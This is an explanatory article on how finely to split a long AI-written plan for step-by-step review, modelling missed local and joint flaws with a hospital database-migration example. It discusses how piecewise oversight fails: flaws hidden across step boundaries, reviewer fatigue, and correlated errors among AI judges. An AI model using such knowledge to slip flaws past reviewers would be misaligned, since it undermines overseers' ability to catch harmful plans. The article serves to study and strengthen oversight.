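# Choosing the step size when a long plan is split for review

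## What splitting a plan for review means

Splitting a plan for review means dividing a long plan into steps that a reviewer, either a person or an AI system, judges one at a time. Whoever divides the plan has to choose how large the steps should be. Small steps are quick to read, but there are many of them, and a mistake can lie in how they fit together. Large steps keep related parts of the plan together, but the reviewer has to hold more in mind at once.

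The question of step size comes up with any long plan. It matters for AI safety because an AI planner may write plans that no person can judge whole. A plan might be too long to read in the time available, or cover more specialties than one person knows. One proposal is for people, or AI systems working for them, to judge such a plan in pieces before anyone carries it out. That only helps if approving every piece comes close to approving the whole plan.

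Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes one source of the proposal, a research project on solving hard problems by combining small contributions from helpers who do not know the big picture. The project's publications date from 2018 to 2022. In *The Open Agency Model*, an essay online by February 2023, Eric Drexler proposed separating the roles of writing plans, evaluating them and carrying them out. His March 2023 follow-up, *Role Architectures*, leaves the choice among plans to people advised by AI systems. Neither Ought nor Drexler settled how large a piece should be. Ought's thought experiment gives each helper 15 minutes, and Drexler writes of "incremental" actions and bounded tasks.

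Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* cites human institutions as a precedent, since they send spacecraft to the Moon even though no single person understands the whole project. The precedent is real, but it is hard to tell from it how well reviewing a plan in pieces works. Those institutions also monitor the work and revise the plan as results come in, so a flaw that reviewers missed could still be caught later.

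### One plan, cut four ways

A hospital with two sites might want to move its patient records into one new database, using a plan with 60 entries such as "copy the allergy table". Each entry is a *basic action*, the smallest unit in the plan, and N is the number of basic actions, here 60. A *step* is a group of consecutive basic actions that a reviewer judges as one item. The *step size*, or granularity, is the number g of basic actions in a step, so if the steps are equal, the reviewer judges N/g steps. A fine cut has small steps and a coarse cut has large ones.

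The plan contains two mistakes. Action 23 writes dates of birth with the day first into a field that expects the month first, so a patient born on 3 April is recorded as born on 4 March. The other mistake involves two actions. Action 7 gives every patient a new number, which is sensible when two sites merge their records. Action 41 attaches old laboratory results to patients by patient number, which would also be sensible if the laboratory files didn't still have the old numbers. If an old number matches another patient's new one, the results go into the wrong chart, and if it matches no new number, they aren't attached to any chart.

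| Number of steps | Step size g | What the reviewer of one step sees | Where actions 7 and 41 fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | A single action with its stated inputs | Steps 7 and 41 |
| 15 | 4 | A small job, such as actions 21 to 24, which read, convert and check the dates of birth | Steps 2 and 11 |
| 5 | 12 | A phase of the move, such as actions 37 to 48, which load the laboratory data | Steps 1 and 4 |
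| 1 | 60 | The whole plan | The same step, 34 entries apart |

The date mistake is a *local flaw*, meaning that a reader can see it from one step and its stated inputs. If the plan is split into 60 steps, the reviewer of action 23 has little to look at besides one conversion rule and the field description to compare it with. If the whole plan is a single step, the same two facts appear among 59 other actions.

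The mistake with the patient numbers is a *joint flaw*, meaning that each step looks sound alone but two or more steps don't fit together. Action 41 relies on what action 7 did, and when two such actions fall in different steps, the link between them is a *crossing dependency*. This link crosses a boundary whether the plan is split into 60, 15 or 5 steps. Only a reviewer who takes the whole plan as one step sees both actions together, and at that size the flaw is local by definition. Whether a mistake counts as local or joint therefore depends partly on where the plan is cut.

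Whether a flaw is local or joint also depends on what the reviewer of a step learns about the other steps. Suppose the sheet for action 41 lists a patient table and a laboratory file as inputs, both described as keyed by patient number. Both descriptions are true, but "patient number" means a different number in each. If the sheet had said "new patient number" for the table and "old patient number" for the file, a reviewer who saw only action 41 could have caught the mismatch. Passing results and context from one step to the next is called a *handoff*, and a better handoff can turn a joint flaw into a local one without changing the step size.

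Hospitals do run into this sort of trouble. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review of diagnostic errors, lists corrupted data and mismatched patient records among the conversion errors that follow a change of record system. Benitez, An and colleagues (2025), in *Data migration, validation and implementation of a new laboratory information system (LIS)*, describe a move in detail: Unity Health Toronto, a network of three hospital sites, switched to a new record system and a new laboratory system on 30 November 2024, and the move gave every patient a new record number. The transfer into the new main record skipped test results for people who had never had a number at the hospital, because another institution had referred their cases for testing or review. (A separate archive did keep them.)

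Before the switch, the pathology department ran 45 consecutive cases through its part of the new system, from order to report, and over 99% of the workflow steps ran without a major deficiency. After the switch, the problems came mostly from the operating rooms and clinics, where tests are ordered. Orders were cancelled automatically, staff left specimens uncollected, and some requests arrived as the wrong test. Separate teams had built the ordering screens and the laboratory side, and only a shared list of specimen types linked the two. Benitez and colleagues traced some of the failures to an analyst who had worked from an incorrect version of that list.

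That is close to a pure joint flaw, but it would be a stretch to blame small steps for it. The department could not test the ordering link before launch because the link was outside the scope of its validation, and it tested built software rather than a written plan. The case shows that parts can get near-perfect marks even when there are serious failures between them, but it doesn't show which step size would have been better.

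### Misses, false alarms and assurance

A reviewer may miss a flaw that they could have seen. The *miss rate* is the probability that a reviewer overlooks a flaw that is present. It depends on the reviewer, the kind of flaw and the step size. Someone who nearly always spots a wrong date format in a single action may well miss it in a list of 60 actions, and a database expert may miss something a nurse would find odd.

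A *false alarm* is a sound step that the reviewer rejects. Suppose the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, whatever their size. A sound hospital plan split into 60 steps would then get 1.2 false alarms on average, and the same plan split into 5 steps would get 0.1. In practice the rate would probably not stay at 2%, since a longer step gives the reviewer more to object to. False alarms waste time, and a needless correction can introduce a flaw into a plan that had none.

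The hospital ultimately wants *assurance*, the probability that a plan accepted after review, with the flaws found corrected, has no serious flaw left. Assurance depends on the planner as well as the reviewer. If one plan in ten arrives with a single serious flaw, and the reviewer misses 20% of such flaws, then 2 plans in 100 are still flawed after review and assurance is 98%. If the planner instead makes such a mistake in one plan in a hundred, assurance with the same reviewer rises to 99.8%. Even without review, the better planner would reach 99%. A fair comparison of step sizes therefore needs the same plans, or at least plans with the same flaws.

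### Cutting for review, dividing the work, checking during the run

The hospital could have its plan reviewed in 15 steps, give the whole job to one engineer, and ask a manager to check progress after each night's work. These are separate choices about how finely to divide the plan for review, how finely to divide the work for execution, and how often a person checks while the work runs. Discussions of human oversight often fail to distinguish them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use software agents, sorts their oversight into four kinds of work: setting limits before they delegate, planning jointly with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Judging a written plan step by step is closest to joint planning, because no step has been carried out yet.

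Dividing the work can change how reliably it gets done without changing how well anyone judged the plan. *One Step at a Time* (2026) contrasts two ways of dividing a task for a language model. In "advisory" division, the model makes or receives a breakdown of the task but still controls the order of the steps. In "enforced" division, a server outside the model controls the order, and the model executes one step at a time. The study measures how consistent and auditable the enforced runs are. Both properties are useful, but a consistent run of the hospital plan would still attach laboratory results to the wrong patients.

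Such evidence becomes relevant to review when the worker on a step sees about what a reviewer of that step would see, and when the failures come from information that did not cross the boundary. An agent that fails for lack of context is then a reasonable stand-in for a reviewer who would have lacked it too. If the agent fails because it cannot do the step at all, the result is weak evidence about review. In the Toronto move, splitting the work among teams helped create the flaw in the ordering screens, and splitting the testing let it through.

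Checks during a run usually serve another purpose. For *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When a result was wrong, most went back through the run from the beginning, found the error, corrected it and had the agent redo what followed. The researchers used this pattern to build a model that places checkpoints to minimise the expected time to a correct result. In a test with 48 participants, intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

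The gain from checkpoints depends on how much work would have to be redone, and in plan review no work has been done yet. Even if the reviewer of the hospital plan finds the date mistake in the last hour, no one has to restore a database. The checkpoint spacing that Zhou and colleagues recommend therefore does not carry over as a step size for review. A study of checking during a run is relevant to plan review if its participants judge things that a written plan would also show, and if it counts the flaws they miss. A study of whether people notice an agent clicking the wrong button fails the first condition, because that mistake would not appear in a plan.

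Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval and only 3% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action. Users can reject a plan because they would have liked a different one, and most single commands are harmless, so neither percentage measures how often users miss a problem, and the gap between them doesn't show that people review plans more carefully than single actions.

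Anthropic measured a miss rate in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers caught it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The flaw was local and the item was about as small as a review item can be, yet most testers missed it. These figures call for some caution because Anthropic published them to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of these prompts, and the testers worked in a mock environment where nothing of their own was at stake. The testers were also trying to finish a coding task, while someone whose only job is to read the hospital's 60 actions one by one would have no other task to return to, though they too would see many sound items in a row.

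### Two opposed intuitions

A common intuition is that smaller steps are easier to check. A mistake is easier to spot in a single action with its inputs, the reviewer can say exactly what they looked at, and a rejection shows what to fix. A reviewer may also be able to judge a small step without understanding what the steps are meant to achieve together, which is much of the appeal when the planner knows more than the reviewer.

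The opposing intuition is that more steps give a reviewer more chances to miss a flaw. This needs a further reason, because one wrong date is one flaw to catch whether the plan comes in 5 steps or 60. There are at least two possible reasons: attention fades over a long series of items, and each new boundary can separate parts of the plan that are wrong only in combination. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that participants missed small but consequential errors when they checked an AI agent's work in a long display of its steps with summaries in between. This fits the worry about attention, but the participants were checking a finished run, and a long display is hard to read wherever the steps are divided.

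In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) argue that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a low-level action, and that an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters among hundreds. They make this argument in a literature review and do not measure either effect. The first claim is about plans that leave out details, which is different from reviewing in coarse steps. A reviewer who takes all 60 actions as one step still has every detail on the page, including the date format in action 23 and the patient numbers in actions 7 and 41, but may not notice them.

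## When smaller steps reduce missed flaws: a simple model

Both intuitions can be right about the same plan, and a small model helps show when each matters more. Its numbers are invented to suit a plan like the hospital's, with 60 basic actions, and nobody has measured them for a real reviewer.

### Local flaws only

Suppose each basic action contains L local flaws on average, and the reviewer of a step with g actions misses each flaw with probability m(g). This miss rate rises with the step size. The plan has N/g steps, and each step contains L·g flaws on average, so

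expected uncaught local flaws = (N/g) × (L·g) × m(g) = L·N·m(g).

The number of steps cancels out because a finer split gives the reviewer more steps to check but proportionally fewer flaws to miss in each. Only the miss rate still depends on step size, and it is lowest for single actions, so the finest split is best if all flaws are local. With L = 0.01, the hospital plan has 0.6 local flaws on average. A reviewer who misses 2% of flaws in single actions leaves an average of 0.012 flaws, and one who misses 24% in steps of 12 actions leaves 0.144.

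A lot depends on what "local" means. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical paper on training a model to check reasoning, assumes that a checker can judge each step from the problem statement and all preceding steps. This assumption is easier to satisfy, because a reviewer who has read everything up to action 41 could remember that action 7 changed the patient numbers. But that reviewer has 41 actions to keep in mind, so their miss rate may be closer to the rate for a long step than the rate for a single action.

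### Why "0.99 to the power n" misleads

A familiar argument seems to favour large steps. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces one version of it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If a language model gets each token (a word or part of a word) wrong 1% of the time, a text of 100 tokens is fully correct only 0.99^100 ≈ 37% of the time. By the same argument, a reviewer who is 99% reliable on each step would be 95% reliable over 5 steps and only 55% reliable over 60.

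The arithmetic is right, but it uses the same 1% chance of missing a flaw whether the reviewer checks one action or twelve. If the risk is 1% for twelve actions, an even share is about 0.083% per action, and 60 actions at that rate again give a 95% chance that no flaw gets through. LeCun's version doesn't have this problem because a token stays the same size however long the text is. Longer plans have more room for flaws, but that isn't a reason to review any given plan in larger steps.

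Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* describes a similar mistake in forecasting. The election forecaster Nate Silver treated Donald Trump's route to the 2016 Republican nomination as six stages, each with about a 50% chance. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 75%. A forecaster who lists more stages without raising the probability of each one to match can make the overall probability as low as they like.

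There is an exact test for whether it helps to cut a step in half. Let r be the probability that the whole step still has an uncaught flaw after review, and r′ the same probability for each half. If the halves are independent, cutting helps when

(1 − r′)² > 1 − r, which means r′ < 1 − √(1 − r).

For small risks, the threshold is just over half of r. If r is 10%, the risk in each half must be below 5.13%. Each half contains half the actions, so it starts with about half the flaws. For local flaws, splitting therefore meets the threshold whenever it lowers the miss rate at all. It fails if the reviewer of a half misses a larger share of flaws than before, perhaps because the other half contained something they needed to know.

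### Adding joint flaws

The new boundary can also hide a mismatch between the two halves. The simplest case is a chain, in which each step uses only the results of the step before it, so a plan with N/g steps has N/g − 1 boundaries. Suppose each boundary hides an uncaught mismatch with probability b, and the reviewer catches any mismatch that lies inside a step. Then

expected uncaught flaws = L·N·m(g) + b·(N/g − 1).

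(The hospital plan isn't a chain, since action 41 relies on action 7, and with denser dependencies the second term can grow differently.)

Now suppose the miss rate is proportional to step size, m(g) = a·g, up to a maximum of 1. Each action added to a step then raises the first term by L·N·a, while the second term falls at a rate of b·N/g². The two effects balance when

best g = √(b / (L·a)).

N has dropped out, so a plan of 600 actions has the same best step size as a plan of 60, as long as both plans are longer than one such step. The longer plan needs ten times as many steps, and about ten times as many flaws get through.

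For the hospital plan, we assume N = 60, L = 0.01, a = 0.02 and b = 0.0025. The best step size is then √12.5, or about 3.5 actions. If uncaught flaws occur independently, the probability of having none is about e^(−m), where m is their expected number. The last column lists this probability as the assurance.

| Step size g | Steps | Uncaught local flaws | Uncaught joint flaws | Total | Assurance |
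|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.012 | 0.148 | 0.160 | 85% |
| 2 | 30 | 0.024 | 0.073 | 0.097 | 91% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.083 | 92% |
| 6 | 10 | 0.072 | 0.023 | 0.095 | 91% |
| 12 | 5 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.154 | 86% |
| 60 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 | 55% |

Single actions and steps of 12 give almost the same assurance, but more than nine in ten of the flaws missed with single actions are joint, while more than nine in ten of those missed with steps of 12 are local. A hospital that knew only the two totals couldn't tell whether to use smaller or larger steps.

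The last row is the least believable. The miss rate has reached its maximum, so the reviewer overlooks every local flaw in the 60 actions yet notices every mismatch. A more natural assumption is that reviewers miss mismatches inside a step as often as they miss local flaws. Under that assumption, L becomes L + b in the formula for the best size, which falls only from 3.5 to 3.2. Assurance for the undivided plan drops to 47%.

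Independence is also a strong assumption. If one misunderstanding spoils several steps, uncaught flaws can come in clusters. With the same average number of uncaught flaws per plan, clustering means that more plans have none and the plans that do have flaws have several.

The closest published parallel concerns checks during a run. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) study a language model that works through a chain of steps. Its work is checked every k steps, and if a check fails, it returns to the last accepted checkpoint. If a check uses c times the resources of a step and each step goes wrong with probability ε, the interval that minimizes total resource use is close to √(c/ε) when c·ε is small. They tested their formula for resource use with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on chains of 16 arithmetic steps, in which about 4.9% of steps went wrong. Of the intervals they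 tried, 4, 8 and 16 steps used the fewest resources when c was 1, 4 and 16 respectively, as they had predicted.

Their checker was a program that made no mistakes, so their optimum balances the effort of checking against the effort of redoing work. (The checkpoint model of Zhou and colleagues simplifies similarly by treating everything before a verified step as correct.) The result supports the square-root shape, but it can't show how quickly a real reviewer's miss rate rises with step size, or how often a boundary hides a mismatch. Zhao and colleagues also find that if the effort of a check grows in proportion to the length of work it covers, the best interval is a single step. The same is true of plan review when all flaws are local, because then adding a boundary doesn't lead to more missed flaws.

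### False alarms, overhead and blind spots

At the earlier rate of 2% false alarms per step, a sound plan with n steps passes with probability 0.98^n. The reviewer therefore wrongly stops a sound plan 70% of the time with 60 steps, 26% with 15 and 10% with 5. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (2026) derives the same law for a search program whose checker can wrongly make it backtrack, and shows that the tolerable false-alarm rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks. For nine in ten sound plans to pass, the rate would have to be about 0.18% per step with 60 steps, 0.7% with 15 and 2.1% with 5.

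These figures assume that the false-alarm rate per step stays the same whatever the step size, the same assumption that made the 0.99 argument misleading. If a step of 12 actions draws twelve times as many false alarms as a single action, having fewer steps makes almost no difference to the total. The real effect is probably somewhere in between, since a reviewer raises some objections only because they can't see what a small step is for.

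The main danger of a false alarm in plan review is a needless correction that introduces a flaw, whereas in a search a false alarm can lose the only route to a solution. Suppose one false alarm in ten introduces a flaw. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per step, each step then adds 0.002 expected flaws, which has the same effect as raising b from 0.0025 to 0.0045. The best step size rises from 3.5 to 4.7.

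False alarms and misses are also linked. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026), which studies AI checkers of step-by-step solutions, treats accepting a flawed step and rejecting a sound one as two ends of a single tendency, strictness. A hospital that asks its reviewer to be stricter should expect fewer misses and more false alarms. If the false-alarm rate per step is the same at every step size, the added strictness should produce more extra false alarms in a plan cut into 60 steps than in one cut into 5.

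The reviewer also needs time to find each step's inputs and work out what the step is supposed to do, whatever its size. If the hospital's reviewer has 120 minutes in total and spends 1 minute per step on this, 60 steps leave 1 minute of reading per action and 15 steps leave 1.75. Using 5 steps only raises this to 1.92, so modest grouping recovers most of the lost time.

This matters more when the reviewer has less time. Suppose a = 0.02 holds when the reviewer has the full 2 minutes per action, and the miss rate doubles when the time halves. Reviewing single actions would then leave slightly more uncaught flaws, 0.172 instead of 0.160. With 60 minutes in total, 60 steps would leave no time to read anything, while 15 steps would leave 45 seconds per action.

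Blind spots are a more serious problem. A reviewer who doesn't know that the new laboratory has stopped using a test code will miss the outdated code as easily in a single action as in the whole plan. If smaller steps don't lower the miss rate, splitting the plan doesn't help catch local flaws, and each boundary between steps still adds a risk.

Omissions may be flaws of this kind. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several types of error in chains of reasoning and found that both people and AI models had the most trouble noticing omissions. Its explanation is that readers can point to a contradiction or an invented fact in the text, but not to something missing from it. If the hospital plan has no action for backing up the old database, all 60 of its actions can still be correct, and a reviewer who sees one action at a time is probably less likely to notice the gap than someone who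 sees the whole plan.

Suppose the reviewer always misses 20% of local flaws and the rest behave as before. This alone leaves an average of 0.12 uncaught flaws in the hospital plan, whatever the step size. The best step size barely changes, to about 4, but assurance at that size falls from 92% to 82%. In a more extreme case, Anthropic's testers missed about 86% of the dangerous commands in single permission prompts. If reviewers missed that many flaws in the smallest possible steps, splitting the plan that finely could remove at most 14% of the local flaws.

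A second reviewer could read the same steps. In the model, if the two reviewers miss flaws independently, the miss rate in steps of 12 would fall from 24% to 5.8%, leaving 0.045 uncaught flaws on average. That is fewer than a single pass in steps of 4 would leave, but it takes nearly twice as long. If the second reviewer's steps began in the middle of the first reviewer's steps, every pair of neighbouring actions would fall within a single step for at least one reviewer.

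Real reviewers are unlikely to be that independent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of AI-written code and text. Two reviews by the model that wrote the pieces, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. When a strong model from another developer did one of the two reviews, the share rose to 56.7%. That wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the other model, so the gain may have come from that model being more capable rather than from using two different models.

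Two larger comparisons suggest that models are likely to share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more similar among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not be enough to avoid shared mistakes, since *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same one.

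The evidence on whether reviewers err independently is mixed. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. But low overlap doesn't establish independence, since two checkers who each independently err on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors. A second reviewer probably helps, but less than multiplying the miss rates would suggest.

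### Finest, coarsest or in between

With the original values, single actions beat pairs when b is below 2·L·a, or 0.0004. That could happen if the handoffs are very good or the planner makes many local mistakes. The undivided plan is best only when b is above 0.24, meaning that each boundary hides a mismatch about one time in four. Between these two values of b, an intermediate size is best. If the miss rate is nearly flat, the undivided plan becomes best at a much smaller b.

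The best step size doubles if b quadruples, and halves if either L or a quadruples. So steps should be smaller if the planner is careless, and can be larger if the reviewer is more attentive. Better handoffs also favour smaller steps, because they lower b.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the best step size varies with the circumstances. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how often an AI checker examined solutions while another model was writing them. The best frequency depended on the models' ability and the computing budget. Less frequent checking worked better as the budget grew, but very infrequent checking made results worse. The aim was to get more correct answers from a given amount of computing, so the specific frequencies don't carry over to reviewing plans.

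The hospital doesn't need to find the exact optimum. If it chooses steps x times too large or too small, uncaught flaws rise by a factor of about (x + 1/x)/2, so a step size wrong by a factor of two leaves about 25% more flaws uncaught. In the worked example, every size from 2 to 6 gives at least 91% assurance. If the estimate of b is wrong by a factor of four, the chosen size changes by only a factor of two, because of the square root.

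The order-quantity model used in inventory planning shows the same pattern. In that model, a firm pays a fixed cost for each order and a storage cost that grows with order size. Dobson (1988), in *Sensitivity of the EOQ Model to Parameter Estimates*, calls the model "somewhat insensitive" to the quantity chosen. This insensitivity applies near the optimum, and in the example assurance is far lower with the largest steps.

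Every action in the model so far has been equally risky, but real actions rarely are. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that risk is also uneven in generated text. They synthesize earlier studies, which they read as showing that only 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context and that a text's reliability depends mostly on those tokens. They haven't fitted this account to data. Zhao and colleagues did observe error rates that varied sharply from one point in their chains to another, even in simple arithmetic.

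Suppose 6 of the hospital's 60 actions, spaced evenly through the plan, contain 90% of the local flaws. The hospital could give the reviewer those six one at a time and the rest in groups of nine. Compared with equal steps of four actions, this reduces the number of steps from 15 to 12, lowers expected uncaught flaws from 0.083 to 0.049, and raises assurance from 92% to 95%. In general, the square-root formula applies to each stretch of the plan with its own values, so steps should be short where flaws are likely or hard to see and long elsewhere. Putting boundaries where little information passes between the two sides also helps, because b is lower there.

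However, somebody has to know which actions are risky before the review starts. Software can learn to identify some of them. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) compared checks triggered by learned warning signs with checks every 3, 5 or 7 steps. Even the best fixed interval cost substantially more than the triggered checks, and on web tasks it was clearly less accurate. But these were checks on running agents, and the warning signs came from the agents' behaviour, which a written plan doesn't show.

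To use the model on a real plan, someone would first have to measure L by having experts label actions as sound or flawed. *Hard2Verify* (2025) did this for AI-written solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and its annotators marked 780 of 1,860 steps (42%) as incorrect. If these steps were basic actions and the other invented values stayed the same, that flaw rate would make single actions the best size.

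Measuring the miss rate requires showing comparable reviewers the same planted flaws at three or more step sizes, because two sizes can't show whether the rate rises steadily or levels off. The same experiment could record false alarms and the time lost per step, and it should separately count the flaws that reviewers miss at every size. The hardest value to measure is b, because a reviewer who sees one step at a time leaves no record of mismatches between steps. A researcher could plant mismatched pairs like actions 7 and 41, each sound alone, and count how many remain after reviewers have approved every step.

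## How dependencies between steps grow as steps shrink

Splitting a plan puts some actions in different steps from the actions they depend on, but it creates no new dependencies. In the hospital plan, action 41 finds patients by a number that action 7 has changed, whether the plan is reviewed as 1 step or as 60. If both actions are in the same step, one reviewer sees them both, but if they are in different steps, each reviewer sees one action and at most a description of the other.

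### Which dependencies cross a boundary

The link between actions 7 and 41 always crosses a step boundary when steps have fewer than 35 actions, while a link between two neighbouring actions crosses only if a boundary falls between them. More generally, if each step has g actions and the boundaries fall at random, a link between actions d places apart crosses a boundary with probability d/g when g is larger than d, and always crosses one otherwise. Step size therefore matters most for short links.

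If each step depends only on the one before it, a plan with n steps has n − 1 dependencies, which is 4 for 5 steps, 14 for 15 and 59 for 60. If any step can affect any other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of steps to consider, which is 10, 105 and 1,770 for the same three plan lengths.

Much of the harm happens while steps are still large, even though the number of pairs of steps keeps growing as they shrink. Suppose that every action in the hospital plan depended on every other, giving 1,770 dependencies. With steps of 12 actions, 1,440 of them would already cross a boundary, and with steps of 4, 1,680 would. Going down to single actions would add only 90 more. But between steps of 12 and single actions, the dependencies would become much more spread out, from 144 in each of 10 pairs of steps to one in each of 1,770 pairs.

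Checking every pair of steps can still miss a flaw that involves three or more. If three data loads each need three hours of an eight-hour night, any two fit, but all three together don't. A plan of 5 steps has 26 groups of two or more steps, and a plan of 15 has 32,752. No reviewer would check them all, but a running total of the hours is enough to check a limit like this one.

### Two exact cases from concurrent programs

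Most plans have no agreed list of checks that would rule out every joint flaw. Such a list exists for certain concurrent programs, in which several processes run at the same time and share data. *An Axiomatic Proof Technique for Parallel Programs I* (Owicki and Gries, 1976) gives a method for proving these programs correct. The person writing the proof places assertions, which are statements that must be true at that point, before each action of a process and after the last one. They first prove each process correct as if it ran alone, then show that no action of one process makes any assertion of another process false.

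If two processes have k actions each, each process has k + 1 assertions. Checking every action in each process against every assertion in the other therefore takes 2k(k + 1) checks. With one action each, that is 4 checks, which matches the smallest example in the paper. With ten actions each, it is 220, and splitting every action in two raises it to 840, almost four times as many.

This is already much less work than following every order in which the actions could happen. Two processes of ten actions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and two processes of twenty actions each can interleave in about 138 billion. Owicki and Gries thought it was too easy to overlook a case when reasoning through every order.

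The quadrupling is also an upper bound on the real work, since many of the checks are trivial. One of their examples searches a list with two processes, one for the even positions and one for the odd. Only one assignment in the odd search changes a variable used in the even search's assertions, and it affects only one clause. The other checks of the odd search's assignments against those assertions need no thought. Likewise, in the hospital plan, an action that only converts dates can't invalidate an assumption about patient numbers.

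Splitting an action in a concurrent program can change what the program does. For example, one process might add 1 to a shared number that starts at 0 while another adds 2. If both additions are indivisible, the number ends at 3. If the second process acts after the first has read the number but before the first has written the new value, one addition overwrites the other. Splitting a written plan more finely for review doesn't change how it runs, so only the growth in the number of checks carries over from programs to plans.

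Lipton took the opposite approach in *Reduction* (1975) and merged actions. Lamport and Cohen describe the idea in *Reduction in TLA* (1998) as reasoning about a coarser model of a system, with larger indivisible actions. A program with fewer actions has fewer cases to check and often needs simpler assertions. In one of Lipton's examples, two processes pass items back and forth between two buffers. While items are being moved, the buffers can be one or two short of the total. If taking an item and putting it in the other buffer counts as a single action, the total never changes, and it follows almost at once that the processes can't get stuck.

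Merging isn't always safe, though. Suppose two processes each need the same two locks but take them in opposite orders. Each can take one lock and then wait forever for the other. An analyst who treats everything the first process does with its locks as one action will miss this deadlock. Lipton therefore requires that a process that has begun a merged action can always finish it, and that the merged actions have the same effect whether or not other processes act in between. He proves that under these conditions, the merged program can get stuck exactly when the original can, and that both have the same possible final results.

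For a plan, this suggests that other reviewers can treat a coarse step as a single action if nothing outside the step uses its data while it is running. For example, a reviewer of another step only needs to know what the dates of birth look like after actions 21 to 24, unless something else, such as a nightly report, reads them halfway through. In that case, the reviewer also needs to know what happens inside the step.

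### Between a chain and a tangle

Most plans probably lie somewhere between a chain and a plan in which everything depends on everything. Circuit designers have a rule of thumb for this middle ground. Around 1960, E. F. Rent, an engineer at IBM, noticed a regular relation between the number of components in a block of a circuit and the number of connections that leave the block. Rent's rule is

T = t·g^p,

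where g is the number of components in the block, T is the number of connection ends at its edge, t is the average number for a single component, and p is below 1. Cutting N components into blocks of g gives N/g blocks, so the total number of connection ends is

(N/g) × t·g^p = N·t·g^(p−1).

Because p − 1 is negative, the total rises as the blocks shrink, even though each block has fewer connections. The numbers below are for a plan with N = 60, t = 3 and p = 0.6.

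| Step size g | Steps | Connection ends per step | Connection ends in total | Crossings in a chain, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 13.3 | 67 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 6.9 | 103 | 14 |
| 1 | 60 | 3 | 180 | 59 |

A dependency between two steps has an end in each of them, so 180 ends make about 90 crossing dependencies if we ignore links to things outside the plan. A reviewer who sees only their own step might well get the wrong impression, because that step becomes simpler and less connected as steps shrink, while the plan as a whole gains links that no one sees in full.

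Applying Rent's rule to plans is an analogy, and the values of t and p here are invented. Circuit designers try to place connected components close together, but planners may not do the same with related actions. To test whether plans follow such a rule, a researcher could record the dependencies in many real plans, split each plan at several step sizes, and count the dependencies that cross between steps at each size. None of the studies discussed below does this.

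The rule does show how much the best step size depends on the pattern of dependencies. Suppose each crossing dependency hides an uncaught mismatch with probability b, as each boundary did in the chain model, and keep the other assumptions of that model. The expected number of uncaught joint flaws is then b·N·t·g^(p−1)/2, and

best g = (b·t·(1 − p) / (2·L·a))^(1/(2−p)).

With t = 2 and p = 0, this is the square-root formula for a chain. For the hospital plan, denser dependencies raise the best step size only from 3.5 to about 4.2 actions, but they roughly double the number of uncaught flaws at the best size, from 0.08 to 0.18.

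If every action depends on every other, the best choice is either single actions or the undivided plan, because each action added to a step removes the same number of crossings and adds the same number of missed local flaws. With b = 0.0025 for each dependency, the undivided plan is better, but its assurance is only 55%. The hospital would do better to rewrite such a plan than to look for a better way to split it.

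### Stating what each step needs and provides

One remedy is to write down what each step assumes about the others and what it guarantees to them, which software engineers call a contract. The reviewer of a step judges whether it delivers its guarantees if its assumptions hold, and someone compares each step's assumptions with the guarantees of the other steps. A contract can also include a complete list of what the step changes. If the contract for action 7 lists "patient numbers" as changed, and the contract for action 41 assumes that the laboratory files and the patient table use the same numbers, a clerk could spot the conflict without understanding either action.

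The difficulty is getting the contracts to agree. *VERDICT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns an AI agent to each function in a C program. A function is a named piece of a program that other pieces can call. Each agent writes a contract for its function, and a separate program, called a verifier, tries to prove that the code satisfies it. Earlier systems handled the called functions first and their callers afterwards. VERDICT's agents all start at once, and each one guesses the contracts of the functions that its function calls.

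Some guesses turn out to be wrong, and the agents correct the contracts by exchanging two kinds of message. When an agent publishes a new contract, a "Supply" message prompts the agents of the calling functions to recheck their proofs. An agent sends a "Demand" message when it needs a function it calls to guarantee more or assume less. In the hospital plan, the owner of action 41 might demand that action 7 keep a list matching old numbers to new ones. One correction can lead to another several calls away, because a function that has to guarantee more may need more from the functions it calls.

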